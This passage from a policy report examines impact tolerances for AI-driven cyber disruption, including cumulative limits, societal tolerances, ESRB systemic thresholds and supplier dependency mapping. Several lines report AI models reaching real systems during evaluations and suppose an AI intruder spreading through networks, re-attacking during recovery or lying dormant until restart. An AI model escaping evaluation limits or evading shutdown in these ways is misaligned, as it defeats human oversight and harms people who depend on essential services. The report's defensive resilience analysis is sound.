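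Hugging Face therefore had no ransom demand to answer and no enemy to deter. The UK rules work well in such a case, because a tolerance applies whatever the cause of the disruption. But organisations often choose their scenarios by asking who might want to harm them, and Hugging Face could not have predicted this attack that way.

It was one of several such lapses. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups.

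Ordinary criminals and state-backed groups have used AI in less dramatic ways. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (summarised in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers used automated packages originally written for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The packages worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without these tools, learned instantly from failure and cost little to run at scale.

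The attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others left the attacker with a foothold inside the network. The NCSC gave no figures for how long the outages lasted, so it is hard to tell whether the victims could have met a tolerance.

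The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), a news release that accompanied its annual review, warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Which assumptions the attacks strain

The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will probably not change what hostile groups want but will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. If so, a given outage would harm users about as much as before, and a firm could set its limit by the same reasoning, but its assumptions about recovery would become less reliable.

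Faster attacks mainly give defenders less warning. If a human team needs a week to work through a company's network, the company has a week to notice. A run as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy could begin at 6 p.m. on a Friday and finish before 9:30 the next morning. None of that time counts against a tolerance, which is measured from when the service stops. Firms that already test on the assumption that their defences have failed, as the PRA wants, lose little from the shorter warning. A firm whose plan depends on catching the intruder halfway, before the backups are affected, would have to recover from much greater damage than it had planned for.

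Low cost lets one attacker try many targets at once. At $168 each, a hundred attempts like GPT-6.2 Astra's would cost $16,800 in computing, although success on one simulated network does not imply success on a hundred real ones. A firm's backups and maps are just as useful when many firms are attacked at once, but its outside help may be less useful. The Bank warned in July that suppliers might be unable to support all their affected clients at the same time. A bank's plan to have a contractor's engineers within three hours is reasonable only if the contractor's other customers don't need them at the same time.

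Recovery plans also tend to assume that the cause of a disruption is over. An attacker, unlike a flood, can respond to the recovery by striking again. The retail bank in the earlier example planned to have its payment software running again by hour 14. Suppose the attacker corrupts the account ledger a second time at that point. The engineers must again restore the ledger (six hours), the payment software and fraud check (three) and the link to the payment network (two), then clear the queue (six). They finish at hour 31, seven hours over the limit, even though every step took as long as planned.

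The evidence for this kind of adaptation is indirect. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, and the NCSC saw attack packages learn from failure, but neither observed an AI system responding to a recovery in progress. Planning for it still seems reasonable, since human attackers already return. The bank's best protection would be to rebuild somewhere the attacker cannot reach. The Bank of England has asked whether it should expect such isolated recovery environments for the systems behind the most critical services.

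A firm may not know when the attacker has gone. It is far easier for engineers to show that a service works than to show that nobody else is still inside. The rules let the firm stay offline while restarting would be unsafe, but they rely on each disruption having an end, because the time limit starts again with the next one. If an intruder stops a bank's payments for 18 hours, waits two days and stops them for another 18, this could count as two outages, each within the bank's 24-hour limit, or as one attack that left customers without payments for 36 hours.

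A regulator could count all outages from the same intrusion as one, but investigators would then have to work out which intruder caused which outage. That would be difficult if several groups were using the same automated packages. It would be simpler to add up the hours of outage.

### Eight outages within the limit

UK tolerances don't account for how often disruptions happen. Suppose an AI system stops the retail bank's outgoing payments for 18 hours once a week for eight weeks. The bank never exceeds its 24-hour tolerance, but its customers go without payments for a total of 144 hours, almost 11% of the period. A single outage of that length would be six times the limit.

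Repeated outages also undermine the 24-hour figure. Staff arrived at it by imagining one outage, and they assumed that customers would have their usual savings and that landlords would be as patient as usual. A family whose rent is late once can get the fee refunded. By the fifth week it may have no savings left, and a small firm that has repeatedly paid its staff late may have lost some of them. Serious harm could then begin after ten or twelve hours instead of 24.

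A cumulative limit would deal with this. The bank's staff could set it the same way as the existing limit, but by imagining a series of outages instead of a single one. Suppose they choose a total of 48 hours of outages in any eight-week period, in addition to the 24-hour limit on each outage.

| Pattern over eight weeks | Total hours lost | 24-hour limit | 48-hour total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outage of 30 hours | 30 | Exceeded | Met |
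| Two outages of 20 hours | 40 | Met | Met |
| 18 hours every week | 144 | Met | Exceeded in week 3 |
| 3 hours every day | 168 | Met | Exceeded on day 17 |

The daily three-hour outage does the most total damage but looks the least alarming under the present rules. The second limit would also change what the bank spends money on. Once the bank can rebuild in 18 hours, the 24-hour tolerance gives it no reason to improve further. To stay within the 48-hour limit under weekly attacks, it would have to cut each outage to six hours or shut the attacker out after the second outage.

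The Bank of England objects that a yearly total would blur the target for each recovery. That is a good reason to keep the limit on each outage, but regulators could set both. A more serious problem is that a bank close to its total would be tempted to restart before it had removed the intruder, so regulators would have to keep letting firms stay offline for safety, as they do now. They might also treat a breach of the total as a sign that the firm needs help, since a firm attacked every week may already be doing everything its supervisors could ask.

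### Outages caused by repairs

AI can also disrupt services without attacking them, because models now find software flaws much faster than before and somebody has to repair them. The Bank's July report collected the early figures. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, published 26 vulnerabilities in its May update, compared with fewer than five in a usual month, and AI had found most of the underlying problems. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

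Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, that new AI models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. By November, the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched over a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

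Before a firm installs a fix, its staff have to confirm that the flaw is real, work out which systems and services it affects, and test the fix. They then have to put it into a live system without breaking anything. If they hurry, they make more mistakes. The Bank expects this to increase operational disruption whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage.

Installing more urgent fixes could use up a firm's tolerance for disruption even without an attack. Suppose a firm installs 20 urgent fixes every four weeks, and one in a hundred causes a six-hour outage. The firm would lose a service about once every 20 weeks. If the number of fixes rose twentyfold, as Mozilla's did, it would have an outage about once a week, or 48 hours of lost service in eight weeks. Each outage would be well under the 24-hour limit, but together they would use up the whole cumulative limit. Firms can install many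 fixes in one update, so the real increase in outages should be smaller, unless rushed testing raises the share of fixes that go wrong.

Waiting to patch is also risky, because attackers can use AI to exploit a flaw soon after it becomes public. In May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms to patch faster and manage the operational risks of doing so, but didn't explain how to balance the two. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risk (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Its advice included patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A limit that counted outages from repairs as well as attacks would at least make a board compare the two risks in the same unit, hours of service lost.

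### Whether defenders gain more

The large number of repairs is also the best evidence that AI helps defenders. Attackers can no longer use any of the 423 bugs that Mozilla fixed against an updated browser. AI has found old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, and in FFmpeg, a heavily tested software library, which suggests that it can clear out weaknesses that people had missed for years. If software contains a limited number of serious flaws, defenders who search first could eventually leave attackers with much less to find.

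Defenders also have advantages in access. Developers have given trusted organisations early use of their strongest models, while attackers who depend on open models are some months behind. An organisation can also examine its own systems more freely than an outsider can, and at low cost. When AISI tested its own computing platform, one model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The search cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

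For most of 2026, real attacks fitted this optimistic view. Software companies issued patches at record rates over the summer, but in September officials had still not seen a comparable rise in attacks. They said much the same at the start of November, three weeks before the NCSC reported a marked rise. Even then, well-run organisations could have stopped most of the attacks it described.

The argument that AI favours attackers rests on defence being more work. An attacker needs one overlooked weakness, while a defender must find and repair many, including those in its suppliers' products. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on. He expected attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term. Defenders also have to check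 possible flaws before anyone can write a repair. Anthropic had reported only about 7% of its candidate flaws by late May, although many of the others may have been false alarms.

Chismon's short-term judgement looks more convincing, because the evidence for defenders consists mostly of counts of flaws that software makers have found or fixed. Users are safe only once their bank or water company has installed the fix, and nobody has published comparable figures for that. The delay is likely to be longest at small organisations. The Bank notes that smaller financial firms often lack the staff and money to speed up their repairs, even though their systems may be simpler. The largest banks could therefore gain an advantage over AI attackers while many smaller organisations that people depend on fall behind.

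## Setting a tolerance for a whole society

A bank's tolerance protects its customers when the bank fails alone. If an AI system stopped several banks on the same afternoon, each could recover within its own limit while the country went most of a day without payments. Someone therefore has to decide how much disruption people can bear when many providers fail together. The Bank of England has done this for payments, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, has proposed a method for doing it more widely.

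### The payments limit

In 2018 the FPC, the Bank's financial stability committee, promised to set limits on disruption to vital services, and it set one in March 2021. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2021), the financial system should be able to complete critical payments by the end of the "value date", the day a payment is due, even after a severe but plausible cyber incident. The committee judged that material economic harm could begin after that point. The value date was also practical because firms already understood it and it fitted the two-hour standard for payment systems, which must also be able to finish settlement the same day.

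The deadline is tied to the payment's value date, so the time available for recovery depends on when the outage begins. The retail bank in the earlier example set itself a limit of 24 hours. If its payments stop at midnight, that limit and the value date end together. If they stop at noon, the bank's limit runs until noon the next day, but the value date ends at midnight at the latest. An attack late in the day therefore leaves very little time to recover. The FPC's limit does not bind this bank because the bank is not systemically important.

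In 2023 the FPC reviewed the limit after a stress test in which a hypothetical attacker corrupted payment data. The test showed that firms might be unable to pay on time if their data were wrong or an outside provider was down. The Bank of England's *FPC Summary and Record* (2023) shows that the committee kept the deadline and extended it to every kind of operational disruption. It also told firms to prepare other ways to limit the damage when restoring a service would be impossible or do more harm than waiting. For example, a bank could offer credit so customers can keep buying things. Firms were told to aim to prevent cash shortages at other institutions, the spread of outages, and a loss of confidence that interrupts other vital services.

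The FPC did not say in these records why it began with payments, but later publications suggest a reason. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) notes that people feel a payments failure quickly, so there is limited tolerance for one. In June 2018, for instance, 5.2 million Visa transactions failed to process correctly during a partial outage. Payments also have a due date that everyone recognises, which makes a limit easier to state.

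The other two services the Bank considers vital are harder to cover with a single deadline. One is moving money from savers to borrowers, which includes taking deposits, lending and trading in shares and bonds. The other is insuring against risk and spreading it, which includes derivatives as well as ordinary insurance. An insurer could probably stop selling new policies for a week without much harm, but a week without paying claims could leave a family homeless after a fire.

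In 2024 the FPC said it would consider limits for vital services beyond payments, but it does not seem to have set any by mid-2026. Liz Oakes, a member of the committee, described only the payments limit in a May 2026 speech. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, a web page updated that July, says future tests will go beyond payments but gives no tolerance for other services.

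### Ten banks inside their limits

Suppose ten banks each carry a tenth of a country's payments, and each has a tolerance of 24 hours of downtime. A system-hour is the loss of all the country's payments for one hour, so each bank's outage adds its share of payments multiplied by the hours it is down. If one bank stops for 20 hours, the country loses 0.1 × 20 = 2 system-hours. If an attacker stops all ten for 20 hours, the country loses 20 system-hours, although no bank has exceeded its tolerance. Together, the ten tolerances would permit a loss of 24 system-hours, a full day without any payments.

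Now suppose the authorities decide that the country can bear at most 12 system-hours in one incident.

| Incident | System-hours lost | Each bank's 24-hour limit | System limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank down for 20 hours | 2 | Met | Met |
| Five banks down for 20 hours | 10 | Met | Met |
| Ten banks down for 20 hours | 20 | Met | Exceeded |
| One bank down for 30 hours | 3 | Exceeded | Met |

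The attack on all ten banks breaches the system limit. A 30-hour failure at a single bank would not, because it would barely change the national total, but it would seriously harm that bank's customers. The country therefore needs both kinds of limit. The larger attack might not breach the value-date deadline either. If all ten banks stopped at midnight and returned at 8 p.m., they might still clear the day's payments before the next midnight and so meet the deadline, even though no money had moved for 20 hours.

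System-hours are a crude measure because they don't show whether banks fail at the same time. Ten banks that each fail for 20 hours on different days also lose 20 system-hours, but nine tenths of payments continue throughout. Simultaneous failures do more damage because banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so a bank that cannot send money may leave others short of it. Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, a paper by Bank staff, that because of such links the system can fail even when individual firms are resilient. A good limit would therefore also set a minimum share of the service that must keep running at any moment.

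One way the authorities could divide the 12 system-hours among the banks is to require every bank to recover within 12 hours, which would cap the total at 10 × 0.1 × 12 = 12. This is simple and safe, but each bank would have to pay for a faster rebuild even for faults that affect it alone, which the country could easily absorb.

The authorities could instead keep the 24-hour limit for isolated faults and set a 12-hour limit for any scenario that could stop many banks, such as an attack on software they all use. Up to five banks could then be down for 24 hours without exceeding the system limit. But in the first hours of an attack, a bank may not know how many others are affected, so it would have to assume that many are and work to the 12-hour limit.

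An uneven division might cost less. If five banks can rebuild cheaply, they could accept 8 hours and leave the others 16, which also gives a total of 12. Customers of the slower banks, which would probably be the smaller ones, would wait twice as long. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) says that the weakest institutions may affect the stability of the whole system, so giving them the longest limits could cost more than it saves.

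Banks could also cover for one another. Suppose five banks return after 8 hours and can each handle 50% more than their normal share of payments, so that the country can make 75% of its payments from then on. If the other five return at hour 24, the total loss is 8 + (0.25 × 16) = 12 system-hours, so the slower banks can keep their 24-hour limit. But a bank cannot see the balances of another bank's customers. Some EU countries have arrangements that keep payments running when account data are unavailable, but institutions must then extend credit to one another and to customers without knowing who can repay.

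### The European proposal

The ESRB's *Advancing macroprudential tools for cyber resilience* (2023) develops a limit for the whole financial system, the systemic impact tolerance objective (SITO). A SITO marks the point beyond which a cyber incident threatens financial stability. Each key economic function, such as payments, would have its own SITO, because the system can do without some functions for longer than others.

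A firm's tolerance mostly measures its own ability to recover, while a SITO measures what the authorities must be able to do once firms have failed to contain an incident. The ESRB also expects SITOs to help firms choose their own tolerances by showing how much total disruption the authorities consider acceptable.

Damage from a cyber incident can speed up once it begins to spread, so authorities need to act before the system is in crisis. The ESRB therefore proposes an "intervention ladder", with an alert threshold and a reaction threshold below the SITO. It gives no values for them, so the figures below are illustrative. They are based on the ten banks, with the SITO at 12 system-hours.

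| Threshold | What the authorities do | Level (system-hours) | Reached if all ten banks stop | Reached if three stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Raise alert levels and start to coordinate | 4 | Hour 4 | Hour 13 |
| Reaction | Deploy policy measures | 8 | Hour 8 | Hour 27 |
| SITO | Treat the incident as a systemic crisis | 12 | Hour 12 | Hour 40 |

If all ten banks stopped, officials would have only four hours after the alert before they must act. They would have to agree in advance who can declare each stage, since several authorities hold the relevant powers.

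The ESRB did not name specific indicators either, but it set out principles for choosing them. A SITO should reflect both the severity and the length of a disruption, because even a mild one can become systemic if it lasts. The metrics should be simple enough for different authorities to understand in the same way. Authorities should set the limit conservatively, even though the system may bear more disruption during holidays. They should also consider whether to adjust it when several functions fail together. Countries should take a consistent approach to functions that cross borders. System-hours are simple and combine severity with length, but they would need some adjustment to satisfy the principle about simultaneous failures.

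The ESRB admitted that choosing the limits would involve "a large element of educated guesswork", because no cyber incident had yet become a systemic event. It wanted authorities to review them periodically, using evidence from exercises and real incidents.

As an incident approaches the SITO, authorities might activate crisis arrangements, notify their counterparts abroad and begin using their powers. Central banks could lend to sound institutions that are short of cash, and regulators could let banks draw on reserve capital to keep lending. These financial tools work only while some banks and the main payment infrastructure are still running. The ESRB thinks that if most of the system is down, authorities can do little beyond payment contingencies such as cash held by the public. The ESRB's *Advancing macroprudential tools for cyber resilience* (2024) therefore considers backup systems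 that could keep key economic functions going, but only a few countries have introduced them for the whole system. Without such systems, officials would have few ways to respond once a SITO was crossed.

The ESRB (2024) said in an April 2024 press release that it was piloting the approach. Its June 2026 warning described the kind of event SITOs were designed for but did not mention them. The ESRB was concerned that AI could help attackers hit many institutions and functions at once, and said there was no fully effective framework for reducing that risk.

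### A definition

Both the FPC's limit and the SITO protect the financial system, but people can suffer serious harm even when that system is not in danger. If pension payments to 50,000 people failed for two weeks, many would run out of money for food while the financial system carried on as usual. Officials therefore have to base a societal tolerance on harm to people.

A societal tolerance here is a limit on how long and how often a service may fall below a minimum level for any part of a defined population, whichever provider fails. Only service that people can trust counts towards that minimum. The tolerance has six parts, shown below with illustrative values for essential payments.

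| Part | What it fixes | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The outcome people need | Receiving income and paying for food, medicine and fuel |
| Population | Who must have it | Everyone in the UK, counted by region and by income group |
| Minimum level | The share of each group that must still have it | 80% |
| Duration | The longest single period below the minimum | 12 hours |
| Cumulative limit | The total time below the minimum | 24 hours in any eight weeks |
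| Trustworthiness of data | When a running service counts as lost | More than 1 payment in 10,000 wrong, counted from the first error |

Let A(g, t) be the share of group g that can obtain the service, with trustworthy data, at time t, and let m be the minimum level. The tolerance is exceeded if, for any group, A(g, t) stays below m for more than D hours, or is below m for more than C hours in total during any period of length W. In the example, m is 80%, D is 12 hours, C is 24 hours and W is eight weeks.

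Each part of the tolerance covers cases that the others miss. If five of the ten banks stop for 20 hours and their customers have no other way to pay, the country loses 10 system-hours, which is within the system limit. But only half the population can pay, so the outage exceeds the societal tolerance after 12 hours. If an AI system stops every bank for five hours a week, no single outage exceeds 12 hours, but the total passes 24 hours in the fifth week. If it alters payment records on Monday morning and engineers find out on Wednesday, the service counts as down from Monday, even though every payment went out on time.

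The figure A includes people who can pay by any means, such as cash or an account at another bank. Regulators discourage firms from relying on their competitors in this way, but a government can be responsible for making sure that alternatives exist. It could meet the example tolerance by helping banks rebuild faster, or by ensuring that four fifths of people in every region can buy necessities with cash. The alternatives count only if they would survive the same attack. A second bank card is no help if the attack has stopped both banks, and shops cannot sell much for cash if their tills depend on the same network.

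Officials could set the longest tolerable outage by the same method a firm uses, but for an outage that hits every provider at once. The resulting limit will usually be shorter than any single provider's.

### Who should choose the limit

The FPC can set the payments limit because it has a legal duty to protect financial stability, which gives it a standard for judging disruption. No committee has an equivalent duty to decide how long a town can go without water, or whether people in a remote valley may wait longer than people in a city for it to be restored. Those decisions determine who bears a loss and how much everyone else pays to prevent it, so elected politicians have the best claim to make them.

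They would need technical help, and responsibilities can be unsettled even within finance. The ESRB's proposal left open who would own a SITO, which authority would update it, and how authorities would share it with firms and other countries. The UK's rules for critical third parties, the outside suppliers on which many financial firms depend, suggest one way to divide the work. The Treasury decides which suppliers the rules cover, generally on the regulators' recommendation, and the regulators write the requirements. For a societal tolerance, Parliament could decide which services and groups to protect and what harm is unacceptable, and an independent body could turn those decisions into limits in hours and percentages.

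If ministers set the limit, they may promise one before a disaster that no operator can meet, then lengthen it afterwards to avoid blame. An independent body would be less likely to do either, but voters could not remove it if it set the limit too loosely. Requiring a public explanation and a parliamentary vote before the limit is lengthened would reduce the risk from either ministers or an independent body.

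PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* reports that the Bank of England wanted payment infrastructures, the firms that use them and the wider market to engage more with one another in setting tolerances. These are the right people to ask about market disruption, but they know much less about how long a family with no savings can manage without its wages. Officials would also need to consult benefit offices, food banks, doctors and the public.

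A limit that covers several providers also requires someone to coordinate the response. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank is preparing an exercise on how the financial authorities would work together during simultaneous cyber incidents. A societal tolerance for power, telecoms and payments would need the same preparation among regulators with less experience of working together.

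### Counting unequal harm

A national total can hide severe local harm. If an island with 1% of a country's population lost its payments completely, each hour of the outage would add only 0.01 system-hours to the national total. The outage could last 1,200 hours, or 50 days, before the country exceeded a limit of 12 system-hours. The definition therefore applies the minimum level to each group separately. With a 12-hour limit for every region, the island would exceed its tolerance on the first day.

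The unit of measurement can have the same effect. If officials measure payments by value, one transfer between banks may outweigh a million grocery purchases. Protecting financial stability may require banks to send the large transfer first. Oakes reports that after a 2024 stress test, the Bank worked with the FCA to clarify that the duty to treat customers fairly should not prevent firms from giving priority to payments that protect financial stability. This is sensible because a financial crisis would hurt poor households too. But a limit designed for the system can delay those households' payments, so they need a separate limit to keep them from waiting indefinitely.

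Poor households also reach the point of serious harm sooner. The ESRB notes that in many kinds of failure, people can keep paying for necessities with the cash they hold. A family with £300 in cash could manage for a week, but a family that spends its last £20 the day before payday has no such reserve. A government that relied on household cash would therefore protect the people who needed help least, unless it also arranged emergency payments for those without cash.

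Some patients can cope with a power cut for so much less time than other people that one limit cannot serve everyone. Suppose 1 household in 200 relies on powered medical equipment with a battery that lasts four hours. A four-hour limit on power cuts for the whole country would protect these households at enormous cost. Giving them batteries that last two days and setting a longer limit for everyone else would be far cheaper. The limit for patients would then apply to interruptions to their equipment, and the authorities would have to show that the batteries had been delivered and kept charged.

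Instead of setting separate limits for different groups, officials could weight the harm, for example by counting each hour a vulnerable household spends without power as ten, and then add up the total. This is flexible, but it would still permit catastrophic harm to a few people if enough others were spared a minor inconvenience. Separate limits prevent that trade, but if the groups are small enough, almost any outage will exceed at least one group's limit, much as a literal reading of the FCA's rules would tie a bank's limit to its most vulnerable customer. A government would probably have to set limits for a modest number of large or especially vulnerable groups and provide individual help to the rest.

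### Publishing the limit

The FPC published its payments limit, but it has delayed publishing at least one decision about its preparations. In May 2020, when the pandemic had taken staff away from other work, it changed its approach to cyber stress testing for at least three months. It withheld this decision because announcing it might have increased the risk of an attack, and published it in March 2021, after work on the next test had restarted.

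The distinction is useful for a societal tolerance. Attackers would learn little from a published limit of 12 hours, since anyone can work out that a country without payments would be in trouble by the end of the day. A published test result showing that the largest banks need 30 hours to recover would help them much more, particularly if it explained why. The thresholds on an intervention ladder are also sensitive, because an attacker could keep each outage just below the level at which officials begin to act.

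The public gains more from knowing the limit itself. Households could decide how much cash, water or medicine to keep, hospitals could plan their reserves, and voters could see whether the government had kept its promise. The effect on confidence is less certain. According to the Bank, uncertainty about how long an incident will last can make its effects worse, so a credible limit may calm people. But if the banks are still closed at hour 11, customers who know the limit has passed could rush to withdraw money from any bank that is open. Officials could reduce this danger by publishing what help will be available after that point.

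Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and a government could always claim that a weakness was too dangerous to disclose. One safeguard would be to give the full test results to a parliamentary committee that meets in private, and to publish them once the operators had made repairs.

### Normalising harm, and capture by industry

Some people will object that a societal tolerance officially accepts suffering. If a government declares that 12 hours without payments is tolerable, an operator that restores them in 11 appears to have done nothing wrong and has little reason to aim for two. Operators may even come to see the 12 hours as downtime they are entitled to.

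This does happen to some extent, as with the retail bank that has no incentive to improve on 24 hours. But a society without a stated limit also tolerates outages. It finds out how long they are only when they occur, and the people affected have no agreed standard on which to base a complaint. Regulators can also require operators to reduce every avoidable outage, while treating the tolerance as the point beyond which failure is unacceptable. Oakes takes this view of the FPC's work. She says it has never been about preventing all incidents, but firms should still do everything in their power to prevent them and to stop those that occur from escalating.

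Capture by industry is the more serious concern. Operators know the most about what recovery costs and how long it takes, so officials depend on them for evidence, but operators benefit from a longer limit. The FPC's experience could be read as evidence for or against capture. It chose the value date partly because the industry already understood it, so the industry's habits may have shaped the limit. In 2023, after a test showed that firms might miss the deadline, it allowed for mitigating actions. But it kept the deadline, which a captured regulator would be expected to lengthen, and told firms to invest in ways of limiting the harm.

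It can help if officials decide how much harm people can bear before they ask operators how quickly they can recover. A gap between the two answers then becomes a problem to fix. If officials ask operators first, they may set the limit to match what operators can already do, and the gap may never appear. Officials could still give operators time to comply, as UK regulators did with their three-year transition, as long as they published the final limit at the start.

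### Switching systems off on purpose

A tolerance can also help authorities decide how long they could keep systems switched off themselves. If an AI system were spreading through a payment network or a power company's computers, and nobody could remove it while those systems were running, the safest response might be to disconnect them. The public would then lose the service, as it would in an attack. Regulators did not design tolerances for this purpose, so this use is an inference from how they work.

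Milder versions of this choice already exist. *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reports that in October 2026 security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take their systems offline. The ESRB has also considered moratoria, legal powers to suspend payments at a failing institution, and notes that they could give the institution time to repair its computers. Governments could declare a national bank holiday for the same purpose, although EU regulations do not provide for one. The ESRB warns that a long closure in either case could erode public confidence.

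The example tolerance allows 12 hours below the minimum level. Suppose the AI system has already stopped payments for three hours when officials order a complete shutdown, and engineers need four hours to restart the network safely. Five hours remain to find and remove the intruder. If the search is likely to take 30 hours, officials can expect from the start to miss the limit, and can begin distributing cash and food vouchers at once instead of waiting for people to run out.

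They would have more time if they had prepared an alternative. If cash and an isolated backup system could serve 80% of every group, the service would stay at its minimum level and the 12 hours would not start. The shutdown could then last as long as the backup did, so the government would know what it had to build to allow a 30-hour shutdown. The backup must be out of the AI system's reach, or the intruder could follow people onto it. Switching off a fifth of the network at a time would also keep 80% running, but the AI system might move to another part before engineers reached it.

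Officials should keep the network disconnected past the limit if an AI system could do more damage by spreading than a longer shutdown would. The FPC lets firms miss the value date for the same reason. The decision to exceed the limit could pass from the regulator to a senior minister, who would have to weigh known harm to the public against an uncertain danger. An automatic restart at hour 12 would be particularly unwise if the limit were public, because an AI system that had found the limit could stay dormant until the network came back.

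A single shutdown may also interrupt several services. If hospitals, telephone networks and banks all use the data centre that officials want to disconnect, the service with the shortest tolerance determines how long it can stay offline. If payments could stop for 12 hours but hospital patients would be in danger after two, the limit would be two hours.

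## Mapping dependencies and shared suppliers

Before officials disconnect a data centre, they need to know which services run on it. UK rules already require each financial firm to map what its important services depend on. Each map helps a firm find its own weak points, but even together, the maps do not show the whole system. The widest failures of recent years came from suppliers that many organisations shared.

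### Drawing one map

A firm starts from the service its customers receive and lists everything the service needs. Staff then ask who provides each item, what that provider depends on, and what the firm would use if the item became unavailable. The PRA doesn't set a fixed depth for this mapping, but a firm has to go far enough to find its weaknesses and test its tolerance. It also has to understand whether its suppliers' subcontractors threaten the service. The same requirements apply to suppliers in the firm's own group, which the PRA warns are often no safer than outsiders.

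The retail bank's map for outgoing payments might look like this, in simplified form.

| Kind of resource | What payments need | Provider | Provider depends on | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Engineers who can rebuild the software | The bank and a contractor | Contractor's staff | A slower in-house team |
| Processes | Fraud check on every payment | Screening company | Cloud company A | Staff check large payments by hand |
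| Technology | Payment software | Software company | Cloud company A | A copy at cloud company B |
| Facilities | Data centre for the account ledger | The bank | Power company | A second site |
| Information | Log-in records for staff | Log-in company | Cloud company A | None |

To find single points of failure, staff remove one item at a time and check whether payments could continue. The log-in company is an obvious one because it has no fallback. Cloud company A is harder to spot because the bank has no contract with it, so it would not appear on a list of the bank's suppliers. If A fails, the bank can check large payments by hand, and it has a copy of its software at B. But its engineers cannot log in to start that copy, so payments stop. A few emergency accounts that work without the log-in company would fix this cheaply.

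A shared supplier also makes a backup much less valuable. Suppose the payment software and its backup are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If both run on the same cloud, and the cloud causes half of each one's downtime, both are down together at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

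A yearly update of the map may be too slow now that AI has firms patching their software far more often.

### Why separate maps do not add up

Even if every bank drew an accurate map, a regulator would struggle to combine them because the PRA lets each firm develop its own method. One bank may write "cloud hosting" where another names forty separate systems.

The maps also tend to leave out suppliers' internal systems. The PRA says firms may ask suppliers for maps of their own, but it does not require this where other forms of assurance work well enough. Suppliers have good reason to refuse, since a detailed map would also help an attacker. Customers often have limited knowledge of suppliers' AI systems. In the October 2026 survey of AI in finance by the Bank of England and the FCA, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so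 for systems from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For the outside systems, 81% relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances.

A bank also cannot see who else is relying on its fallback. Suppose ten banks each have a contract with the same recovery company, which can rebuild two banks' systems at a time and needs 12 hours for each bank. Each bank tests its recovery alone and meets its 24-hour limit. If an attacker hits all ten together, the company finishes two banks by hour 12 and two more by hour 24. The other six miss the limit, and the last two wait until hour 60.

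Some dependencies run through other banks rather than suppliers. The Bank of England cites work by Kotidis and Schreft (2022) on a cyberattack in the United States that hit a technology company and left several of its client banks struggling to send payments. Other banks, which might never have dealt with that company, then received less money than they expected and had to draw on reserves or borrow.

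### ION, CrowdStrike and the cloud

On 31 January 2023, criminals used ransomware against ION, whose software processes trades in exchange-traded derivatives (contracts that firms use to hedge or bet on prices). The attack affected 42 clients, including large banks and brokers, and some went back to recording trades by hand. ION began to reconnect clients about a week later. The US derivatives regulator could not collect accurate data from brokers, so it suspended its weekly report on traders' positions for three weeks.

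The Bank says the attack did not affect financial stability, but notes that ION worked in a concentrated market. Mapping would have added little for ION's clients, who already knew they depended on it but had no substitute they could switch to within days. That November, ransomware hit ICBC Financial Services, a firm that clears trades in US government bonds. The Bank found that the wider damage was limited because traders had several other ways to deal.

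The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 involved no attacker. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, and the company sent out a faulty update that crashed the computers using it. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. A disproportionate share of these machines were in large organisations, so the failure disrupted airlines, hospitals, broadcasters and some financial services on the same morning. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

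CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike said 97% of its software was back online. An organisation that ran the same security software on its main and backup computers could lose both at once, and a map that listed them only as two sets of servers would not have shown the shared software. The ratio between the 78 minutes and the six days is the important number for setting tolerances, because attackers who can push a bad update through a trusted supplier need very little time inside it to cause days of disruption.

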